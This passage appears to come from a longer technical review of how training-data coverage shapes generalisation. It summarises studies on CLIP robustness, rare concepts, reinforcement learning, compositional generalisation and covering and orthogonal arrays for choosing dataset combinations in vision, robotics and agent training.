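Researchers can test whether a model generalises more directly with images, because the LAION dataset is public and they can search it for anything that resembles the test images. In zero-shot classification, CLIP classifies pictures without training on the test's categories. It compares each picture with captions such as "a photo of a duck" and picks the closest match.

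CLIP was unusually robust when it appeared in 2021. Most models trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on a newer test set built in the same way, while CLIP lost about 6. It differed from those models in several respects, and Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tried to separate them. They used a measure called effective robustness:

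ρ = (accuracy on the shifted test) − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

The function β gives the accuracy on shifted data that an ordinary ImageNet model would have at the same ImageNet accuracy, so a model does not get a higher ρ merely by being better overall.

To test whether captions were responsible for CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained some models on the photographs with these captions and others on the same photographs with the ordinary class labels. The two groups were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than the original CLIP.

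They then trained a model on about 15 million Flickr pictures without text, and taught it the ImageNet categories from the small share of pictures whose captions contained a category name. It scored 35.7 per cent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 on the shifted tests, close to the 37.9 and 19.9 of a CLIP model trained on the same collection with full captions. Changing the prompts or the training objective also made little difference to robustness, and earlier work had already ruled out the number of images, which left the make-up of the training set as the main cause of robustness.

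This was good evidence for broad collections, but it did not show which part of their breadth mattered. Varied photographs might have taught CLIP what a duck looks like in any style, or the crawl might simply have contained many drawings of ducks.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested this by removing the drawings. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as photographs, stylised images (such as paintings, sketches and clip art) or ambiguous cases, then trained classifiers to sort a deduplicated set of about 200 million images. They applied strict thresholds and obtained 57 million photographs and 16 million stylised images. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed photographs with stylised images. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of CLIP models trained on 57 million images each.

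| Training images | Tests with photographs | Tests with stylised images |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by stylised images | 39.0 | 40.8 |

When trained only on photographs, CLIP was about 40 per cent as accurate on stylised images as when trained on a random sample, and this ratio barely changed between 4 million and 57 million training images. Most of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise across styles therefore came from seeing stylised images in training, and adding more photographs would be a poor way to close the gap.

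Some of the ability did transfer. An accuracy of 17.8 per cent is far above chance, and models that had seen more photographs needed fewer stylised images to reach a given score. On unusual photographs, the photograph-only model was as robust as the others. The researchers estimated that only about 8 to 14 per cent of the random sample was stylised, though many more images were ambiguous. That share was unplanned, but a designer who had thought of drawings could have included it deliberately.

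### Common and rare concepts

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) collected 4,029 concepts from 27 tests and counted how often each appeared in five image-text datasets. They counted a picture only if its caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging program also found it. They compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

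On average, performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀ n

where n is the number of matching pictures, and a and b depend on the model and the test. If b were 10 percentage points (an invented value), going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of a bird would add as much accuracy as going from 100,000 to a million. Steady gains in accuracy therefore require exponential growth in data, much as Kandpal and colleagues had found for rare facts in text.

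The pattern remained after the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, and it also appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic image-caption pairs, so near-copies of test images can't explain it. But the study mostly compared different concepts, and common objects may also be easier to recognise, so the slope may not equal the gain from adding pictures of one concept.

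More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in every dataset. How often each concept appeared correlated strongly between datasets, from 0.63 to 0.97, even though one dataset was more than 100 times larger than another and their builders had used different filters. Another crawl would probably contain few examples of the same concepts. Combinations of concepts are even rarer.

Udandarao and colleagues measured the effect with 130,000 test pictures they gathered of 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on these than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points. The gap was smaller for the larger models, so capacity made up for some of the missing examples. Current image models, which came after these experiments, may be considerably more accurate on rare objects.

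### What later training can build on

A gap in pretraining would matter less if later training could fill it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Researchers have disagreed about whether this teaches new skills or only makes existing ones more reliable.

They often measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

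pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts has a pass@128 (the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts) of about 72 per cent. If it solves the problem in 0.01 per cent of attempts, its pass@128 is about 1.3 per cent. If reinforcement learning raises pass@1 but not pass@128, it has probably made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally.

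Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, studied the question with models whose entire training history they controlled. A program generated arithmetic problems with a chosen number of operations and worded them as stories, for example about animals in a zoo or teachers at a school. The researchers trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of these problems, then used reinforcement learning to train them on 200,000 more problems. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right.

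In one experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning improved pass@1 on problems of that length but left pass@128 unchanged. On longer problems it raised pass@128, most reliably when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the model could already solve occasionally. Training on these also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the original model had almost always failed. Zhang and colleagues think this explains why studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills. Studies that found no new skills had mostly tested mathematics and coding, which pretraining covers heavily, while those that found gains had used tasks it hardly covers.

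Another experiment varied the share of pretraining data that used a second story setting. The model saw problems of up to 20 operations in the first setting, but only two-operation problems in the second. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0 or 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, the model failed to transfer its skills to that setting. At 1 per cent it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations. The model therefore needed some pretraining on the second setting, but simple examples were enough.

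The 1 per cent figure is hard to apply to other training runs. It amounts to about 100 million tokens here, but to 150 billion in a 15-trillion-token run, far more than a web corpus contains on most specialised subjects. All the models in the experiment were the same size and had the same amount of pretraining, so the experiment can't show whether the share or the number of examples matters. In Gu and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies, the frequency needed to learn a fact fell as models grew, so a large model might need much less than 1 per cent.

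*The Coverage Principle* (2025) offers a theory of what pretraining has to provide. It uses "coverage" to mean the probability that a pretrained model gives to good answers, rather than the share of cases that appear in a dataset. Either can be high when the other is low. Allen-Zhu and Li's training data included every person's employer, but their model could rarely name it when asked, while Raventós and colleagues' transformers solved regression tasks that were not in their training data.

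According to *The Coverage Principle*, coverage in this second sense is necessary and sufficient for success, both in later training and in sampling many answers and keeping the best. The paper argues that predicting the next token tends to improve this coverage, but that average loss can be a poor guide to it. A model can lower its loss by predicting common phrases better while still giving almost no probability to the correct solution of a rare problem.

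Developers can also add missing material during mid-training, the stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues gave some models extra next-token training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, then used the rest of a fixed compute budget for reinforcement learning. On the hardest problems, these models did 10.8 per cent better than models that used the whole budget for reinforcement learning.

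## Whether models handle combinations absent from training

The million scraped pictures in the first section include hearts in four colours, and green circles and squares, but no green hearts. A model trained on them could still recognise a green heart if it had learned shape and colour separately, and then a designer would not need to add every missing combination. Researchers have tested this with small datasets, choosing which combinations to leave out.

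### More pictures or more pairings

Uselis and colleagues describe each of their datasets with two numbers, n and k. Each of the two factors, such as colour and shape, has n values, and each value appears in training with k values of the other factor. Training therefore covers n × k of the n² combinations, and testing uses the rest. With ten digits, ten colours and k = 4, a model trains on 40 kinds of coloured digit and then has to name the digit and the colour in the other 60.

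They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, from scratch. To favour the network, they picked the version from each run that did best on the test combinations. With n = 3 and k = 2, it was almost perfect on combinations it had seen, but its accuracy at naming digits dropped by about 78 per cent on new ones. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one factor dropped much less, by 3 to 17 per cent.

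The experiment mentioned in the first section, where four times as many pictures did little for new pairings, used k = 1, so each colour appeared with exactly one shape. This was an unusually hard test, because if every red thing is a circle, no number of pictures can show whether a label refers to the colour or the shape. However, extra pictures also failed to help in a later experiment with photographs of real objects and k = 2.

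Adding combinations did help. With 60,000 coloured digits in both cases, accuracy on unseen combinations rose from 66.0 per cent when k was 4 to 95.1 per cent when k was 8. Adding values also helped, even when k stayed the same and the seen combinations made up a smaller share of the grid. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a robot trained on a third of its possible commands succeeded at 85.1 per cent of the rest when there were 180 commands in total, but only 29 per cent when there were 48. The number of different combinations seen in training may therefore matter more than their share of all possible combinations.

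### Adding red to square

An image network turns each picture into a vector before naming what is in it. In a linearly factored representation, the vector for a combination is the sum of one vector for each value:

v(red square) = v(red) + v(square)

If this holds, simple arithmetic gives the vector for a combination that never appeared in training. The scraped million has no green hearts, but it has everything on the right-hand side of this equation:

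v(green heart) = v(green square) − v(purple square) + v(purple heart)

Subtracting the purple square from the green square cancels the shape and leaves the difference between green and purple. Adding that difference to the purple heart turns it green.

Uselis and colleagues prove that, with such a representation, two combinations per value (k = 2) are enough to build a classifier that gets every unseen combination right. If each of the two factors has n values, there are 2n unknown vectors and 2n seen combinations, each of which gives one equation. These equations don't determine the vectors uniquely, because adding a vector to every colour and subtracting it from every shape changes none of the sums. They remove this ambiguity by requiring the vectors for each factor to sum to zero.

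The proof assumes that the sum rule holds exactly for every combination, including the unseen ones. It also assumes that the value vectors span 2n − 1 dimensions, so that no mixture of colours can look like a change of shape. Each seen combination must have the same number of examples, and other differences between pictures, such as position, must average out within each combination.

The seen combinations also have to connect all the values. Uselis and colleagues arrange them in a closed chain where each combination shares a value with the next, for example red circle, red square, green square, green triangle, blue triangle, blue circle and back to red circle. If red and green appeared only as circles and squares, and blue and yellow only as triangles and hearts, every value would still have two partners. But no picture would combine values from both groups, so nobody could work out the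 vector for a red triangle. Connecting s shapes and c colours takes at least s + c − 1 combinations.

### Training has to produce the structure first

The theorem assumes an additive representation, which a network starting from random parameters would have to learn. The experiment with n = 3 and k = 2 had the same arrangement as the chain of six combinations above, and its accuracy on digits collapsed. Since the combinations seen in training were connected and balanced, the most likely explanation is that the network's vectors were not additive in the way the theorem requires.

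Uselis and colleagues tested this by measuring R², the share of the variation in the vectors that the sum rule explained. Networks trained on less than about 10 per cent of the combinations could not reliably distinguish the values. Between 25 and 75 per cent, the vectors contained the right information, since a new classifier trained on every combination could extract it, but the original networks scored only 60 to 80 per cent on unseen combinations. R² passed 0.8 only when training covered more than 75 per cent of combinations, and accuracy was then above 90 per cent on most datasets. The networks therefore had to train on most combinations before they acquired the structure that makes a few sufficient.

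Models pretrained on large image collections already have some of this structure. When the researchers applied the two-combination method to vectors from such models, the best one scored over 90 per cent on at least one factor in every dataset, but none was perfect. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2, which learns from images without captions, did best on shape. Training on more combinations still helped. A small classifier using vectors from a large DINO model got 70 per cent of unseen combinations right after training on a quarter of all combinations, and 95 per cent after training on 93 per cent of them.

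In a later paper, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, the same researchers (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) prove that a model needs an additive representation to meet two requirements. It must classify every combination correctly after training on any permitted subset of them, and its predictions must not depend on which subset was used. The proof covers factors with two values and classifiers that apply a linear function to the vectors. CLIP, DINO and a similar model called SigLIP had only partial additive structure, and accuracy on unseen combinations was higher where that structure was stronger.

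### Drawing unseen combinations

In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Their test bed, the Visual Generative Lab, trains small models from scratch on simple 64-by-64-pixel drawings. The model receives the requested shape, colour, size or count as separate inputs, and a program checks whether the drawing matches.

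One experiment used four shapes and eight colours, which make 32 combinations. The researchers divided 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 training images evenly among 8, 16 or 24 of these combinations. Spreading the same number of images over more combinations improved accuracy on the unseen ones, even though each combination then had fewer images. Adding images without adding combinations made no consistent difference. With 10,000 images spread over 24 combinations, the models drew every unseen combination correctly.

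They then varied the numbers of shapes and colours, using about 15,000 images each time. The table shows the settings they ran three times, where k is the average number of colours seen per shape.

| Shapes × colours | Combinations seen | Minimum to connect all values | k | Accuracy on unseen combinations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 8 | 8 | 11 | 2 | 38.4 |
| 8 × 8 | 16 | 15 | 2 | 42.0 |
| 4 × 16 | 16 | 19 | 4 | 59.1 |
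| 4 × 8 | 16 | 11 | 4 | 89.6 |
| 8 × 8 | 32 | 15 | 4 | 100.0 |
| 4 × 8 | 24 | 11 | 6 | 100.0 |
| 8 × 8 | 48 | 15 | 6 | 100.0 |

The results of about 40 per cent at k = 2 hardly test the theorem, though they seem to contradict it. In the first row, the eight combinations have to include eight colours, so each colour appears with only one shape, and eight combinations are too few to connect twelve values. The third row also has too few combinations. In the second row, 16 combinations could connect all the values, but only in an almost perfect arrangement, which a random selection is unlikely to produce.

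The fourth row is a better test because 16 random combinations will usually connect 12 values. Its average is 89.6 per cent, but three runs on the same combinations ranged from 68.8 to 100 per cent, so chance differences in training also mattered. The comparison with the theorem is loose because the theorem is about classifiers and these models generate pictures. The first section's scraped pictures also cover 16 of 32 combinations, and this result suggests that a model trained on them might handle many of the missing 16, including green hearts. However, the scraped pictures are much less evenly spread, with 60 red hearts for every black one.

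The improvement was larger for colour and count. As nominal coverage rose from 25 to 75 per cent, the share of drawings with the right number of objects rose from 38.2 to 97.4 per cent. But Sethi and colleagues gave every combination the same number of images, so the total number of images and the length of training grew with coverage. The result at 25 per cent also varied greatly between runs, and accuracy was no higher at 50 per cent coverage than at 25. The experiments with a fixed total number of images are better evidence that coverage itself matters.

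Accuracy on shape and count did not improve with coverage. Even at 75 per cent coverage, the models drew the right shapes only 10.0 per cent of the time and the right number of objects 46.4 per cent of the time. In 79 per cent of the drawings, neighbouring objects touched and merged into one blob that matched no shape. The grid had only 12 combinations, so few were left for testing. Size and shape also interfered with each other, even though they were specified separately. A radius of 12 pixels describes a different outline for a triangle than for a circle, and most of the size errors were triangles about 8 per cent too large.

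### Between and beyond the trained values

Every test so far has paired familiar values in new ways. Sethi and colleagues also tested interpolation, which uses new values between the trained ones (such as a radius of 12.5 pixels after training on 12 and 13), and extrapolation, which uses values outside the trained range. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Property | Values in training | New values within the range | Values outside the range |
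|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Radii of 5 to 20 pixels | 96.8 | 51.5 |
| Position | Up to 18 pixels from the centre, across and down | 97.4 | 29.7 |
| Rotation | 45 to 315 degrees | 100.0 | 68.0 |
| Count | 2 to 7 objects | not applicable | 52.5 |

The models could usually draw circles with radii up to 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above. When the researchers shifted the range of sizes used in training, these limits moved with it. Results for rotation varied so much between runs that a single run could have suggested either that models can draw new angles or that they can't. Of ten models trained on identical data, four drew practically every new angle correctly, while three failed near 0 degrees, the angle farthest from the training range.

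The problem persisted with more data and with a larger model. Raising the number of images from 10,000 to 80,000, with the same amount of training, made no difference beyond the variation between runs. A model about 14 times larger did better on position and count on average, but not on size or rotation. An unfamiliar value for one property could also reduce accuracy on another. When the requested position was out of range, accuracy on familiar sizes fell from nearly 100 per cent to 8.9 per cent. CLIP's weakness on drawings after training only on photographs may be a similar failure, with style as the unfamiliar value.

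Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, found the same contrast after training more than 5,000 image classifiers on six datasets. They graded each test by the minimum number of factors that a test picture shared with its closest match in training. When the minimum was zero, so that the test included values never seen in training, no model did well. When all the factors matched, almost every model was perfect. In between, accuracy mostly rose with the number of shared factors, even though the researchers held the number of training pictures and combinations constant. The same kind of model can therefore score well or badly on a benchmark, depending on how closely the new combinations resemble those in training.

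Camposampiero and colleagues also improved accuracy without changing the data. They gave a standard network a separate first layer for each factor and let the factors share nearly all of the remaining network. This increased the parameter count by at most 16 per cent and raised accuracy on unseen combinations by an average of 23 percentage points. On CLEVR, a dataset of rendered scenes with simple objects, accuracy rose from 24.7 to 54.3 per cent. Missing combinations are therefore only part of the problem, and a different architecture can sometimes compensate for them. But this method requires labels for every factor, which a web corpus does not have.

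### New sequences that do the same thing

In text and code, a combination that looks new can be equivalent to one the model has already learned. For example, suppose a model has learned to sort the letters of a word and then return the most common one. A benchmark might test it on returning the most common letter and then sorting the result. The steps are in a different order, but the answer is always the same.

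Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, call such sequences composition equivalent. They trained small transformers to apply two to six simple functions, or modules, to strings of letters. "Direct" models learned to output only the final result, while "step-by-step" models also wrote out the result after each function.

When every function replaced letters according to a random table, no two sequences of functions had the same effect, and direct models got none of the unseen sequences right. The researchers then added a function that leaves the string unchanged. It can go anywhere in a sequence without affecting the answer, so many test sequences now had an equivalent in training, and accuracy became nearly perfect. With a more varied set of functions, including sorting and keeping only the vowels, accuracy rose from about 0 to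 about 80 per cent as the share of test sequences with an equivalent in training rose from 0 to 100 per cent.

Even partial equivalence between training and test sequences can inflate scores. Pruthi and colleagues normally treated two sequences as equivalent if their outputs matched on at least 1 per cent of inputs. When they raised this threshold to 95 per cent, accuracy was 84 per cent on the test set that supposedly shared nothing with training. A benchmark builder who removed only near-exact equivalents could easily mistake that score for evidence that a model can combine functions in new ways.

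Module coverage, the other half of the study, concerns where each function appears. Pruthi and colleagues measured the difference between training and test sequences of length ℓ with

D_pos = (1/ℓ) Σ_j Σ_m P_test,j(m) ln[P_test,j(m) / P_train,j(m)]

where P_test,j(m) is the share of test sequences with module m in position j, and P_train,j(m) is the same share in training. Suppose half of the test sequences begin with sorting and half with keeping the vowels, but 90 per cent of the training sequences begin with sorting. The first position then contributes 0.51 to the sum. It would contribute nothing if the shares were equal, and its contribution would be infinite if a function that opened some test sequences never came first in training.

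Accuracy fell steadily as D_pos rose, for both kinds of model. Step-by-step models were nearly perfect on random splits of sequences with the same number of functions, even with the random letter tables. They became unreliable when the number of functions changed, mainly because functions then appeared in unfamiliar positions. Writing out intermediate results let the models combine functions in new ways, provided that training had included those functions in similar positions.

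The researchers found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a larger language model, Llama 3-8B, to predict the output of programs from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. Accuracy rose substantially when the training set contained other programs for the same task, but only slightly when it did not. This difference remained after they replaced the function names with random strings. They caution that real programs differ in many ways at once, so equivalence may not explain the whole gain.

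### How far toy results carry

Most of the networks in these experiments were small, and their training pictures varied in a few clearly labelled ways. A web corpus has thousands of nouns and adjectives. LAION-400M may have no melted apples, but it probably shows apples with far more than six other adjectives. If the pattern from coloured shapes held there too, many of the missing noun-adjective pairs would do little harm, at least for common words. Gaps should matter more for rare nouns, which appear with fewer adjectives. This is only an extrapolation from toy data, and photographs have many more factors, which often occur together.

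Sethi and colleagues tested eight pretrained image generators with requests for simple red objects. The best, FLUX.2 klein, put them in the right place 89.4 per cent of the time, pointed arrows in the right direction 74.4 per cent of the time and drew the right number of objects 58 per cent of the time. No model followed a requested size better than chance. The researchers did not control the models' training data, so the failures may come from cases missing from that data, captions that seldom mention an object's width, or something else.

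In language tasks, more data can still help models handle unseen combinations. *-CFQ* (2020), which used questions about facts in a database, found that larger training sets kept reducing errors on new combinations, although the task remained hard at every size. Those models are old, but the result is a reason not to generalise too quickly from the picture experiments, in which extra data barely helped.

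Recent evidence from a much larger model favours variety. *CompoWorld* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 35 billion parameters on 1,000 records of an agent at work, from either single software environments or environments combined into larger ones. On AutomationBench, a test of agents, the model trained on combined environments scored 33.33, against 12.83 for the one trained on single environments. On a test of banking tasks, the scores were 17.53 and 9.62. The combined environments also produced more complex tasks, so some of the gain may come from harder examples. Fine-tuning also builds on whatever combinations were already in the model's pretraining data.

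## How to choose which cases a dataset must contain

A dataset usually can't include every combination of the factors that vary, because there are too many. The designer lists the factors, sets a range of values for each, chooses which combinations to include, and decides how many examples each one needs. The designer then tests a trained model on combinations left out of training and revises the design where the model fails. Each range should extend slightly beyond the values expected in use, because networks often do badly outside the values they trained on, as the drawing models in the Visual Generative Lab did.

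Choosing the combinations is hard to do by intuition. Even ten factors with only four values each make 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations.

### Covering every pair

A far smaller set is enough if the designer only needs every pair of values to appear. Ten factors with four values each make 45 pairs of factors, and each pair of factors has 16 pairs of values, so there are 720 pairs of values to cover. A single example covers 45 of them.

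A covering array is a table with a column for each factor and a row for each case, in which any two columns contain every pair of values at least once. NIST, the US standards institute, gives an array of five rows for four factors with two values each. A designer could use it to choose drawings:

| Shape | Colour | Background | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | Red | Plain | Small |
| Heart | Green | Patterned | Large |
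| Circle | Red | Patterned | Large |
| Circle | Green | Plain | Large |
| Circle | Green | Patterned | Small |

There are 16 possible combinations, but these five contain every pair of values, such as a green figure on a plain background. The reduction grows quickly with the number of factors. *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* (Colbourn, 2004) describes a construction that covers every pair for ten factors of four values in 31 cases.

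An orthogonal array is stricter, because every pair of values must appear equally often. If each pair of v-valued factors shows every pair of values λ times, the array has λv² rows. This balance stops a model from learning false associations, such as that red things are usually circles. The review *Orthogonal Arrays* (2025) credits the statistician C. R. Rao with introducing the idea in the 1940s. Rao also proved that such an array with k factors needs at least 1 + k(v − 1) rows. For ten factors with four values each, this minimum is 31, but the number of rows must be a multiple of v² = 16, so the array needs at least 32.

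Software testers use covering arrays because failures tend to depend on very few settings. NIST reports that most involve only one or two, and that it has never seen one involving more than six. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to a dataset of handwritten digits, using the coverage of combinations to pick training sets that made models more robust and test sets that challenged them more. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) describes a way to measure which combinations one dataset contains and another lacks. A developer could use it to find what users ask for that the training data omits.

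One test is enough to expose a bug in software, but a neural network may need many examples of a pair before it learns anything from them.

### Sixteen tasks out of 64

Suppose a robot has to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons. That makes 64 tasks. If we number the values of each factor from 0 to 3, one way to choose 16 of them is to set

button = (object + container) mod 4

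where "mod 4" means the remainder after dividing by 4. The table shows the button for each object and container.

| | Container 0 | Container 1 | Container 2 | Container 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Object 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Object 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Object 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each cell of the table is one task, so each object is paired with each container once. Each button appears once in every row and every column, so it is also paired with each object and each container once. The 16 tasks therefore contain each of the 48 possible pairs exactly once. The other 48 tasks are available for testing, and each consists of three pairs that already appear in the 16. For example, object 0, container 0 and button 1 never occur together in the 16 tasks, but any two of them do.

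Wang, Wu and colleagues ran this experiment at Berkeley with a simulated robot arm (*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, 2026). A motion planner produced the demonstrations, and a network learned to imitate them from camera images, the arm's position and the three instructions. The researchers kept the total number of demonstrations the same however many tasks they covered, and included every object, container and button at least once in training.

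| Training tasks | Most pairs they can cover (of 48) | Loss on training tasks | Loss on unseen tasks | Success on unseen tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 0.0065 | 0.0342 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 24 | 0.0066 | 0.0155 | 23.9 |
| 16 | 48 | 0.0067 | 0.0076 | 82.3 |

After training on four tasks, the robot had seen every object, container and button but still failed at nearly every new combination of them. This failure did not show in the loss on training tasks. Among training sets of the same size, robots did better on the unseen tasks that contained more pairs they had seen in training, so performance depended on more than the number of tasks.

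A robot trained on 16 tasks chosen by an orthogonal design had a success rate of 78.2 per cent on the 48 tasks left out. Training on all 64 tasks gave a rate of 78.6 per cent, but this was measured on tasks the robot had practised.

Success also levelled off at around 16 tasks when the researchers sampled sets at random, subject to every value appearing, so careful selection does not fully explain the result. A random 16 of the 64 tasks covers on average about 33 of the 48 pairs (69 per cent), which may often be enough. In a simpler version with only objects and containers, success levelled off at about eight of the 16 tasks, even though every remaining task was a pair the model had not seen. Covering all the pairs seems to be a safe rule for independent factors, but models do not always need it.

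Another test used human demonstrations of 27 tasks, nine of which were chosen for training. The robot's success rate was 11.7 per cent on the training tasks and 13.0 per cent on the others. The similar rates are encouraging, but both are low, so the robot had not learned much that it could transfer.

### Why sparse training fails

Wang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much the average loss can rise from training to testing. This limit is the largest possible loss multiplied by the sum of three differences between the training and test distributions: in how often each individual instruction appears, in how the instructions are combined, and in what the robot sees and should do for a given full instruction.

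This helps sort the causes of failure, but it does not predict which training set will work. Suppose the test uses all 64 tasks equally. On a scale from 0 to 2, the difference in how instructions are combined is 1.875 for a training set of four tasks that share no values and 1.5 for the orthogonal 16. Yet the set of four fails almost completely, while the set of 16 nearly matches full training. The formula compares whole instructions, so covering all the pairs hardly lowers the difference.

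A fine-tuning experiment was more informative about the cause. The researchers trained a robot on four of the 64 tasks: object 0 with container 0 and button 0, object 1 with container 1 and button 1, and so on. It did these well, but its success rate on the other 60 was only 0.4 per cent. After brief further training on one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, that rate rose to 54.7 per cent. A robot trained from scratch on the same total number of demonstrations did much worse.

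The tasks in this result were no longer unseen, since each had been demonstrated once. But one demonstration is far too little to teach a robot to grasp and place an object, so it must already have had those skills and lacked only the connection between the separate instructions and the separate actions. The four tasks did not require it to learn that connection, because the object alone identified the whole task.

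In the same experiment, fine-tuning on only 16 or 32 demonstrations improved success on new combinations more when they came from the designed orthogonal set than when they came from randomly chosen tasks. But a robot that had started with the orthogonal 16 could get worse after fine-tuning on one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, probably because it overfitted to those demonstrations.

### When fewer cases work better

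When there were few demonstrations, training on the 16 orthogonal tasks gave better results than training on all 64, but the advantage shrank as the number of demonstrations grew. With 320 demonstrations, for example, a laboratory can record five for each of the 64 tasks or 20 for each of the 16. Both sets contain every pair, so the larger set adds only new triples, which are unnecessary for an independent task, and it has fewer examples of each task.

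This seems to conflict with Sethi and colleagues' finding that spreading a fixed number of drawings over more combinations helped. But their smallest sets still had about 200 drawings per combination, and the added combinations included new pairs of shape and colour. Covering more combinations with fewer examples of each is worthwhile when it adds relationships the model has not seen and leaves enough examples to learn from.

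Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, found much the same with language models. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, manages its context and organises its work. The researchers divided harnesses into five components (system prompt, tool interface, observations, context management and workflow) and made three versions of each, giving 243 possible combinations. Rao's limit requires at least 11 rows here, and the number must be a multiple of nine, so they used an orthogonal array with 18 rows.

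They then trained a four-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on each set of harnesses, with the same training budget each time. The table gives success rates in per cent on two sets of office and coding tasks. "New" harnesses combine the same components in ways that the orthogonal set left out. Claude Code is a commercial harness from outside the designed space.

| Harnesses used in training | ClawGym-Bench, new | ClawGym-Bench, Claude Code | PinchBench, new | PinchBench, Claude Code |
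|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.3 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 41.0 |
| 3, with every version once | 48.8 | 43.8 | 49.0 | 48.8 |
| 18, random | 47.9 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 48.7 |
| 18, orthogonal | 52.8 | 45.4 | 56.2 | 51.5 |

Training on all 243 harnesses gave worse results than training on the orthogonal 18, even though the 243 included the combinations used for testing. Training on three harnesses that together showed each version once worked about as well as training on 18 random ones. This training came after pretraining, but the experiment compares designed and random sets of equal size more directly than most of the robot experiments do.

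### When pairs are not enough

In the robot's 64 tasks, the right container never depends on which button comes later, but many real tasks have dependencies of this kind. Wang and colleagues built a task in which the robot places two objects in different containers, and the instruction names a container only for the second object. The robot can put the first object in any other container, so it has to take account of the second part of the instruction while carrying out the first.

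In one robot experiment, every training set had 12 tasks, but the sets differed in how many of the 12 possible pairs of first object and forbidden container they included. With more pairs, the robot succeeded more often on new tasks and was less likely to use the forbidden container. With fewer, it did better on the training tasks, since each pair had more demonstrations. A designer therefore needs to know which factors act together and to cover those combinations most fully.

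Changing the architecture did not remove this requirement. Giving the robot only the instruction for its current step helped on the independent tasks when training included few combinations. But on the dependent task, the robot could not have learned to avoid the forbidden container from any amount of coverage, because its input did not include that instruction.

If the right action depends on three factors jointly, covering every pair of values can fail completely. Suppose the robot should press the button when its number equals (object + container) mod 4, and otherwise leave it alone. The 16 tasks in the table above were chosen by this same rule, so a robot trained on them would never see a case in which it should not press.

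An array that covers every triple fixes this, but it takes more rows. Three factors of four values need all 64 combinations, though with more factors the array can have far fewer rows than there are combinations. For eight factors of four values, Colbourn gives such an array with 88 rows, out of 65,536 combinations.

### Which factors to list

An array's usefulness depends on the factors in its columns. In *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) chose factors for real robots at ByteDance and grouped them into properties of the object, its position and angle, and the environment. For picking up objects, they used four kinds of surface (transparent, diffuse, mirror-like and light-absorbing) and four kinds of shape (cylinders, dishes, rods and irregular).

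The researchers began with four of the 16 combinations, chosen so that each surface and each shape appeared once. They trained a model, tested it on all 16, added demonstrations where it did badly, and trained again. After four rounds, the training set contained seven combinations. One of the original four, absorbent and irregular, which describes a towel, had a low success rate after the first round despite being in the training data. Some cases are harder to learn than others, so giving every combination the same number of examples can be wasteful.

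Models could handle new combinations of some factors but not others. The team described the direction of a shadow by its horizontal and vertical position on the table. A model trained on shadows at the bottom right and middle left could also handle shadows at the middle right and bottom left. The team also described a lamp by its side of the table and the direction it pointed. Training covered a lamp on the right pointing left and one on the left pointing right, both of which light the object. Swapping the values gives a lamp on the left pointing left, which leaves the object in the dark. Learning to combine familiar values would not prepare a model for this scene, because the object was lit in every training example.

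Xiao and colleagues recommend checking that factors combine before relying on them, and choosing those that most affect success. They left out colour because it changed the pictures noticeably but had little effect on the robot's success. They also warn against dividing factors too finely, which makes the data expensive, or too coarsely, which leaves gaps.

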